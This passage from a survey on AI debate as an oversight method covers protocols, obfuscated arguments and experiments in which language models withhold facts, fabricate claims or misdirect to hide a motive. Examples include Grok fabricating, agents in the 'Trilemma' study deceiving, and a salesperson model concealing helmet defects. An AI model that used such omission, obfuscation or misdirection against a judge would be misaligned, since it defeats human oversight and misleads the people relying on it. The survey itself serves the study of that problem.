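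In a version for human players, the image is a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice claims a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can conclude that Alice is telling the truth, because Bob sees the whole photograph and has good reason to expose a lie. A single adviser has no opponent to expose a lie, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an experiment in which many of the judges' mistakes came from a lone human adviser obscuring the evidence.

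With AI systems, designers can also make sure that the opponent knows what the speaker knows. The two debaters can be copies of the same model, and Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's earlier internal computations, which they say would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob could then learn about the auditor's shares from Alice's computations, but he would still need evidence that the judge could check.

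Even then, the guarantee covers only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine which true arguments the debaters choose to support it.

### When telling the truth wins

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a model in which debaters can mislead the judge only by leaving things out. They do not use Dung's argumentation frameworks, which take the arguments as given, because they want to connect arguments to facts about the world.

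In Kovařík and Carey's model, feature debate, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature, and the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. Each debater announces an answer, and they then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge estimates the number from the revealed features, and each debater is rewarded for having an answer closer to the estimate than the opponent's. They ignore lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it and penalise the liar.

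If the correct answer depends on at most N features, telling the truth is the best strategy. Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, so the other cannot stop the judge from reaching the correct answer. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

One of their counterexamples is a claim that is true only if several features are all present. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and the judge gives each part a 50% chance of working. Each debater can reveal five features. In fact, all ten parts work. One debater reveals five working parts, and the other reveals irrelevant features, such as the colour of the casing. The judge then puts the probability that the machine works at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Both debaters can foresee this, so their best answer is 3%, although the correct answer is 100%.

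Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A judge who reasoned like Grossman's buyer, and who knew that the debater had inspected every part, would infer from the debater's talk about the casing that no part is broken.

Another solution, as in Lipman and Seppi's model, is to accept the claim that all ten parts work unless the other debater can point to one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey think such general claims are probably critical to debate's success, but their model does not include them.

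The model gives better results when each feature is a separate piece of evidence. The judge can assign each piece a weight (the natural logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false) and add up the weights. Each debater does best by presenting their strongest evidence. Suppose the evidence for a claim has weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the evidence against it has weights of 3 and 1, and each debater can present two pieces. If the judge starts at 50%, the debate gives a total of 5 − 4 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. All the evidence together gives 7 − 4 = 3, or 95%. The error depends on the difference in total weight between the evidence each side leaves out, so the judge would reach the right answer if those totals were equal.

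Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting bad debates by changing the order of the speakers. If this makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still be badly wrong, as in the example of the machine, where the judge's estimate is 3% whoever speaks first.

### Withholding information to keep it confidential

A debater may have a good reason to withhold information. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is right but should not see the records. In another example, a company wants to prove to a prospective partner that a molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure, which is a trade secret.

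A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Such proofs exist for ordinary computations, but checking the conclusions in these examples also requires a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. Chiesa and colleagues represent these sources as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query. They prove that no method can give a zero-knowledge proof for every computation that uses an oracle, even if the verifier has enough time to repeat the whole computation.

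Their proof uses an artificial version of the molecule example. There are 2ᵐ possible molecules and m tests, and every test result is an independent coin flip. The claim is that some molecule passes all the tests, and the secret is which molecule does. Working alone, the verifier has almost no chance of finding such a molecule. With 100 tests, the chance of finding one within a million attempts is less than 1 in 10²⁴.

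The proof compares two worlds that differ in the results of a single molecule:

1. In one world, a randomly chosen molecule passes every test. An honest prover who knows this molecule must be able to convince the verifier.
2. In the other, that molecule has its ordinary results and no molecule passes every test. A dishonest prover can pick the molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and send exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent. The verifier must reject them.

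The messages are the same in both worlds, so the verifier can tell the worlds apart only by testing that molecule. To order the test, the verifier must know the molecule's structure, which is the secret. So the result rules out even a weak form of privacy called witness hiding, which lets the verifier learn something about the secret but not enough to identify a molecule that passes.

Adding an opponent does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only the defender knows it, it must stay hidden from the opponent and the judge even if they cooperate. Chiesa and colleagues show that a debate with this property would give a private proof without an opponent, because a single verifier could play both the honest opponent and the judge. No such proof exists for the molecule problem, so no such debate exists either.

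The result rules out a general method that would let a debater keep any secret and still have the guarantees of debate. A particular secret may be easier to protect, because real test results are not independent coin flips. The proof also assumes that the honest opponent runs in polynomial time, since the verifier has to play that part. It therefore does not cover debates whose honest opponent needs unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 theorem.

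Chiesa and colleagues get around the problem by having the physician or laboratory digitally sign every answer, so that anyone can verify it without asking again. The AI system collects the signed answers, keeps them private, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they are genuine and support its conclusion. This method needs no opponent and relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that collision-resistant hash functions exist. But the physician sees everything the system asks about, and the employer has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers.

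The signatures prove that the answers are genuine, but not that the physician saw all the relevant records. If the system left out a record of fainting fits, the physician could answer honestly and the conclusion could still be wrong. To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the records were complete, for example by matching them to a digital fingerprint of the full file from the employee's clinic.

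## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Bob won the debate about prime numbers because he could work out which half of Alice's count was wrong. A debater with limited computing power may be unable to do this. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem came up repeatedly when they tested debate with people. A dishonest debater could split a false argument into steps so that neither side could feasibly find the wrong step. They called such arguments obfuscated.

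### How the problem arose

The debates were about physics problems, and the judges knew less physics than the debaters. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. At first, dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers or change what their words meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop this, for example by letting a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. Obfuscated arguments still worked under the new rules.

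Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know RSA-2048 is not prime. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She picks a number X and says RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor within about 2,000 steps by repeatedly halving the range, but nobody knows a feasible way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer.

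Bob can point out that the test shows Alice is wrong. Alice can answer that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. Each debater now has a long argument and says that the other's contains an error somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, Bob's will all be correct, and Alice's almost certainly will be too.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart because they look so different. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and one error could undermine them. They published two of these honest arguments, each of which had about 30 steps even though less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

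They also give a recipe for building obfuscated arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, an if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. So one of Alice's two assertions is false and the other is true, but neither debater knows which is which.

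Alice can split each assertion again in a similar way, using a new claim that is 50% likely to be true. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

### Why this is different from withholding

A good question could have brought out what Juror 9 knew about the witness's eyesight, but Alice has nothing to disclose because she doesn't know which of her 1,024 assertions is false. Irving and colleagues had suggested reading a debater's internal computations to expose lies, but Bob would learn nothing useful from reading Alice's.

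Drawing an inference from Bob's failure to name the error doesn't help either. A judge who holds it against him will accept Alice's false claim, but a judge who excuses it must also excuse a dishonest Bob who says that a correct argument contains an error he can't find.

Black and Hunter's theorems avoid the problem by putting no limit on computation. They compare the outcome with everything that follows from the participants' pooled beliefs, however long it would take to derive. The factors of RSA-2048 follow from the number itself, so the theorems count the counterargument among these consequences even though no participant can produce it.

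Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checking would reveal its flaws. Random checking can do this if the argument is short enough, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps fail. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. Later protocols require Alice to give an argument that is either robust or possible for Bob to check in full.

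### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this protocol, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is.

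Obfuscation fails because Bob can check every step himself, assuming both debaters can predict how a person would judge each step. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because the honest debater only has to check the written argument.

People sometimes disagree, so in another version Alice gives a probability for each human judgement. In one example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. She excludes one and estimates that three-quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

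Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem limits this by assuming that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² instead of with the argument's length. But even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

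Writing out the argument is the larger burden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may answer a question quickly using shortcuts learned in training, while a justification that people could check might be as long as the training data. Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full argument has a million steps. If she wrote out her own reasoning and then expanded only the step that Bob disputed, she would need 2,000. But Bob would have to choose that step without seeing the justifications, so Alice could obfuscate again.

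The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes and give the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If the copy gives a wrong answer about where the factors lie, Bob can prove it. This requires Bob to invent problems whose answers he knows and that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, inventing such test problems is too hard.

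### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice give a short argument without requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate, first published in 2025, works as follows:

1. Alice, the "prover", answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the "estimator", gives a probability that the answer is yes.
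2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. This subclaim becomes the next claim to split.
5. After d rounds of splitting, human judgement settles the last claim.

Alice and Bob's rewards are zero-sum. Alice receives a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. After that, she is rewarded if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and penalized if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, his previous probability is compared with human judgement instead.

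Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to point to a probability that is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will probably be off by only one point. She gains very little from a flaw she can't find.

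The main theorem uses a number ρ, explained below, that measures how sensitive Alice's splits are to errors:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up and her splits are stable, she can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- **Average-case soundness:** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here c is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

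With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/256 (about 0.0039). If she answers a fifth of the questions wrongly, Bob can limit her average reward to about 0.0031 plus η. Training for reward therefore favours honesty if η is well below 0.0008, the difference between the two figures. The soundness result covers only the average over many questions, so Alice may still gain from answering a particular question falsely.

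Bob's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. The second factor is about a billion when q is ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

### Why Bob's strategy depends on Alice's

The soundness proof constructs Bob's strategy by correcting his probabilities step by step. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice's strategy can detect a difference, on average, between his probabilities and the truth, the proof adjusts his probabilities to reduce it. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can no longer find errors large enough to exploit.

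Each correction uses Alice's own strategy as the test, so it produces a Bob who can handle that particular Alice. If she changes her strategy, he may need a new one too. In game theory this is a Stackelberg setting, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained.

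Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but training has to find it some other way.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to do so with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about long reading passages. Bob's probabilities did not improve reliably, and the smallest model's strategy as Alice barely changed. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method more than the models' size. But the models were small, the debates were shallow, and no test included a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol stops obfuscation in more capable systems.

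### What makes an argument stable

A split is ρ-stable if the verdict has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each answer to a subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition that had affected the main theorem. The original definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to earlier ones. The new one uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is wrong without taking the other answers into account. The two can differ when errors are related. For example, if exactly one of ten answers is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has a 10% marginal chance of error, but the last is certain to be wrong if the first nine are right.

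If a claim is true only when all ten of its subclaims are true, this pattern of errors always reverses the verdict, even though each answer is wrong only 10% of the time. Such a split has ρ = 10, and a proof that needs 100 correct steps has ρ = 100.

Completeness depends on stability because Bob may also lie. Suppose that ρ = 4, there are three rounds of splitting, and Bob gives a true claim only a 20% chance, an error of 0.8. To make his next probabilities consistent with this, he has to be wrong by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 on some subclaim. Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error. If Bob stays consistent, the error can shrink to 0.05 in the next round and to 0.0125 in the last. The stakes rise fourfold each round to compensate. Alice loses 0.8/256, or about 0.003, from Bob's false estimate at the start, and she gains at least 0.0125 when human judgement exposes the error.

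In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) emphasise that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Alice may lose if her only argument for a true claim is unstable, but instability does not help her win with a false claim.

Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020, because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate. She had asked how to distinguish honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, but the protocol rejects both. As a partial answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

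Another reader asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is. Irving answered that the debaters must have similar abilities and that Bob must know what Alice knows, for example by seeing her reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The protocol therefore handles flaws that neither debater can find, but not flaws that only Alice knows about.

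### Checking a random part of a robust argument

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the split, and the debate continues with it. At the bottom level, the judge checks Alice's answer.

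In the paper's main example, an AI system has done social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, but at most half do. Then she has wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob checks a random paper from her two-thirds, he catches a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. He doesn't need to know in advance which papers she has misrepresented.

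If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry is enough to create her majority. Bob then has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. With 99 papers, the numbers are:

| Papers that Alice counts as support | Fewest false entries if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to other rules. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the verdict. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable.

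When Alice counts 66 of 99 papers as support, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 is enough. The total is 66/17, or about 4. When she counts 50, each is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the verdict. The weights of these answers add to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

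Over d levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 4³ = 64, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level. If Alice could rely on bare majorities of 50 at every level, ρᵈ would be 50³ = 125,000.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer all the subclaims and her splits are stable enough. Bob's random checks work against any strategy Alice uses, so he doesn't have to adapt to her as he does in prover-estimator debate. They also work on every question, not just on average. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, provided they repeat the debate enough times that a false claim is very unlikely to survive.

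### Why no similar protocol can do much better

The same paper proves that this number of checks is close to the minimum. Suppose an argument has d levels and every split in it has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then any method that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is at least 58 questions.

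If a method asks fewer questions, reversing some set of bottom-level answers would change the verdict, yet the method is unlikely to ask about any of them. It will then usually get the same answers whether the claim is true or false.

The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the case with one human judgement, but only because Bob has already examined the whole argument. The bound also assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different and that human judgement is a black box, so a protocol can't examine how the judge reaches an answer. Some classical proof systems gain power by using the details of a computation, but according to the paper, doing the same with human judgement is implausible.

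### When the prover leaves papers off the list

Bob's one-in-four chance of catching a lie depends on the list of papers being complete. Suppose there are 99 relevant papers, of which only 40 support the assumption. Alice lists those 40 and 20 of the others, leaving out 39. She correctly says that 40 of her 60 papers support the assumption, so Bob can check every entry without finding a lie. Her split is also stable, with ρ = 40/10 = 4, because reversing the verdict would take ten changes among the 40 supporting papers.

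The theorem avoids this case through Definition 3.1 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Let x be the original claim, y the list of subclaims, z the answers to them and L(x) the correct answer to x. The agreed rule M can accept or reject the list. If it accepts, the definition requires that

M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever every answer in z is correct.

Every answer on Alice's list is correct and the majority vote is "yes", but the correct answer to the original claim is "no". A rule that accepts this list therefore does not satisfy the definition. The soundness proof relies on this requirement for the inference that a false claim must have at least one false answer beneath it. Alice's list has no false answers, so Bob has no lie to find. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate uses the same inference.

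The guarantee therefore depends on the judge being able to reject an incomplete list. The paper says that people should be able to verify easily that the rule satisfies the definition. It also allows the rule to reject hard-to-verify lists that may be correct, and a debater who proposes a rejected list loses. But a judge who sees only Alice's 60 papers cannot know that another 39 exist.

One solution is to agree on a source that determines what belongs on the list, such as a particular database search. The judge can then repeat the search and compare the results. Doubly-efficient debate can include the search as a step in the argument. The caffeine review begins with a literature search, so Bob could challenge a missing study as an error in that step, just as he can challenge Alice's decision to exclude one.

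Bob could also name a missing paper, but the October 2026 protocol only lets him object to the split's sensitivity or choose something on the list. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in their experiments, where a dishonest debater could make several correct statements that were misleading together. The honest debater had to dispute one of them, though none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything said in that round. Bob could use that question to point out the missing papers, if he knows about them and the judge can confirm that they exist.

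Another option is to make Alice assert, as an extra subclaim, that her list is complete. In the example, this subclaim gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 4 to 5, so Bob would choose to examine it one time in five. Alice would then have to defend it. If she argued that none of 200 journals contained another relevant paper, one exception would refute her, so this split would have ρ = 200, and Bob could reject the argument as too sensitive even if her list was complete. To defend the subclaim when it is true, she would need more robust evidence, such as several independent searches or a register that the judge could check directly.

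## Experiments with language models that argue selectively

A rule that requires a complete list protects the judge only if someone can tell when an item is missing. How much this matters in practice depends on whether AI systems leave items out when doing so helps them, whether opponents supply the missing items, and whether judges consider that something may have been left out. Few experiments address these questions directly. Most experiments on AI debate assign each system a side and measure which side the judge believes, without recording what either system chose to omit.

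### Do models leave things out when it pays?

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests withholding directly. In its game, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message to a receiver, who then estimates every fact. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make at most eight checks, and often fewer. The sender's score rises when the receiver overestimates some of the facts and gets others right. It falls slightly for every fact the sender states and falls again if a check exposes a lie, but there is no penalty for leaving a fact out.

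Five language models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table shows how much each sender omitted, weighting each fact by its importance to the sender, and the sender's average payoff on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Sender | Omitted, 12 facts | Payoff | Omitted, 24 facts | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 0.51 | 50% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 0.51 | 54% | 0.50 |
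| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 0.53 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.43 | 77% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.47 | 60% | 0.45 |

With 24 facts, every model omitted at least half. This does not show that they meant to mislead, because stating even a favourable fact had a cost. The two models that omitted the most earned the least, and Mahmud and colleagues suggest that Gemini's omissions made receivers suspicious. But Gemini's messages were also much less convincing than the others', so the omissions may not fully explain its low earnings.

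Mahmud and colleagues got clearer evidence by replaying the match between Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check them, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of any fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped fabricating and instead revealed only favourable facts. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under these rules, so Grok's selective disclosure did less damage than its lying.

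In Grossman's and Milgrom's work, sellers who cannot lie end up revealing everything. Grok could not lie either, but it did not reveal everything, so preventing lies was not enough to produce the exhaustive disclosure that Black and Hunter's theorems assume. But the game has no opponent, and the comparison between rules covers only one pair of models.

Newer models also withhold when they have a secret to protect. *Trilemma* (2026) gave AI agents a preference to defend in a group discussion and a confidential motive for it. Of the 140 agents that ran on open-weight models, 41 made explicit false claims, as did 4 of the 20 that ran on Claude Opus 5 and 2 of the 20 that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 66 agents steered the others away from the truth without making any specific false claim. A further 28 did not deceive anyone. Most of these avoided factual statements and declined to explain their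 preference, even under pressure.

Both groups withheld the motive, but an agent that openly declines to explain itself reveals that something is missing, so a judge can ask about it or allow for it. Misdirection, which resembles what Sakama and colleagues call a half-truth, also hides the fact that something is missing, so the transcript would look complete.

Saying something that helps an ally but not an opponent is harder than simply leaving out a fact. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, tested language models on this with the board game The Chameleon. All players except the chameleon know which word on a shared list is the secret word, but they don't know who the chameleon is. Each player says one word as a clue, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. If the vote is right, the chameleon can still win by guessing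 the secret word. A good clue therefore shows the other players that the speaker knows the word without revealing it to the chameleon.

With four players and 16 words, the players who know the secret word could ignore it and always vote for whoever spoke first. They would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess the word wrongly 15 times out of 16, so they would win about 23% of games. GPT-5 players facing a GPT-5 chameleon won none. They caught the chameleon in 64% of games, so it must have guessed the word every time it was caught. Karabag and colleagues found that telling models to reveal less barely helped, but directly altering a model's internal activations did make it conceal more.

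The Chameleon tests whether models can conceal a secret, not whether they withhold an argument. It is still relevant to the idea that a selective participant may find it too hard to choose what to leave unsaid. GPT-5 failed at a small problem of this kind, but that offers little protection in a debate, because a debater who wants to hide one damaging record can omit it without inventing a clue, much as the senders in *Verification Required* omitted facts. More capable models have also appeared since.

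In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference between withholding and lying inside a model, mainly the small Llama-3.1-8B. They call withholding key information a lie of omission and stating something false a lie of commission. They compared the model's activations on contrasting prompts and found a direction that separates the two kinds of lie, then shifted the activations along it while the model answered.

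| Instruction | No shift | Shifted towards the instructed kind of lie | Shifted away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie by omission | 96% | 98% | 13% |
| Lie by commission | 75% | 95% | 6% |

Each figure is the share of 100 test cases in which the model produced the kind of lie its instructions called for. Huan and colleagues treat omission and commission as opposite ends of one direction, so a shift away from omission is also a shift towards commission. The model may therefore have replaced its omissions with false statements, and the fall from 96% to 13% doesn't establish a way to make a debater disclose everything. Because the prompts told the model to omit things, the test shows that it can withhold information but not whether it would do so without being told to.

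Their other experiment gives the model a motive instead of an instruction. The model plays a salesperson who knows a product's benefits and drawbacks and answers three rounds of questions from a buyer who has heard a rumour about one drawback. One AI judge scores the salesperson's honesty against the facts. Another, which is not given the facts, gives a sales score for how appealing the product sounds. More honest salespeople got lower sales scores. Shifting the model's activations towards honesty gave higher sales scores at the same level of honesty.

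A published pair of transcripts shows that this shift can still leave a defect undisclosed. The product is a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users and has a fastener that fails more than 30% of the time. When the buyer asks about allergies, the unmodified salesperson first says that only a tiny fraction of customers have had any problems, and admits the 5% figure only after further questions. The modified salesperson warns of severe reactions in its first answer and scores 7 out of 10 for honesty, compared with 4 for the unmodified one. Neither mentions the fastener. The modified salesperson is more truthful about what the buyer asks, but a participant following an exhaustive strategy would also have volunteered the fastener defect.

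### Does an opponent supply what is missing?

Researchers usually measure the value of an opponent by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong about half of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges were up to 88% accurate, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also studied debates in which the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that these debates did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

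An opponent who has read the hidden text can quote a passage that the speaker left out. But these experiments assigned the debaters opposite answers and scored only the judge's verdict, so they do not show how often a debater deliberately left out a passage or how often the opponent then quoted it.

Two later studies tested people who began with beliefs of their own. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played every adviser and debater and could cite reference sources. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total, and each person judged only one exchange.

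| Study | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In both studies, debate between two opponents helped the judges, but advice from a single adviser did not. The gain in the second study looks larger partly because the judges in its debates started below chance. Guessing between the two possible answers would have raised their accuracy to 50%, and they finished less than eight percentage points above that.

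In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions with a lone adviser, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

The transcripts give a partial explanation. Two AI models searched them for persuasion strategies, and both detected conflicting evidence being used for about 67% of claims in debates, compared with 43% to 56% in consultancies. Having an opponent therefore seems to bring more contrary evidence into the discussion. But the analysis does not identify evidence that the other side had and left out, so the study tests how models defend an assigned side rather than how they withhold evidence.

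Both studies also give the opponent an advantage that real disputes may not. The two debaters were copies of the same model, so neither was likely to know a decisive fact that the other did not. The results are relevant to Milgrom and Roberts's condition that someone who wants the right verdict can prove the missing fact. They suggest that debate helps when the opponent is about as well informed as the speaker, but they do not cover cases where only the speaker knows the fact, such as a company that alone knows about its auditor's shares.

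An opponent may also help some judges more than others. Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the human judges. When the models were not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started far above the human judges, so they had fewer errors for a debate to correct.

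A debater assigned to defend a wrong answer may believe it, and then the debate does not test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured four models' beliefs before the debates. They asked each model 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated these questions in front of a less capable AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

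All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. This fits the claim that lying is harder, but it could also have happened because the judge shared the debaters' moral views. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with about 85% agreement across repeated debates. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show that the winners were right.

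In a separate comparison of single arguments, GPT-5 rated those that went against a model's own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and citing more evidence. A judge therefore cannot assume that a debater's case will be visibly weaker when it argues against its beliefs. The experiment did not test whether the debaters left out their own reasons for disagreeing, an omission that Sakama's definition of a dishonest argument requires.

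When debaters were free to choose a side and knew that the judge had been assigned a character who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. If both debaters do this, nobody argues the other side. The theorems rule this out by making one debater's gain the other's loss, and most experiments rule it out by assigning sides. Carro and colleagues also ruled it out in their sequential debates by assigning the second debater whichever side the first had not chosen.

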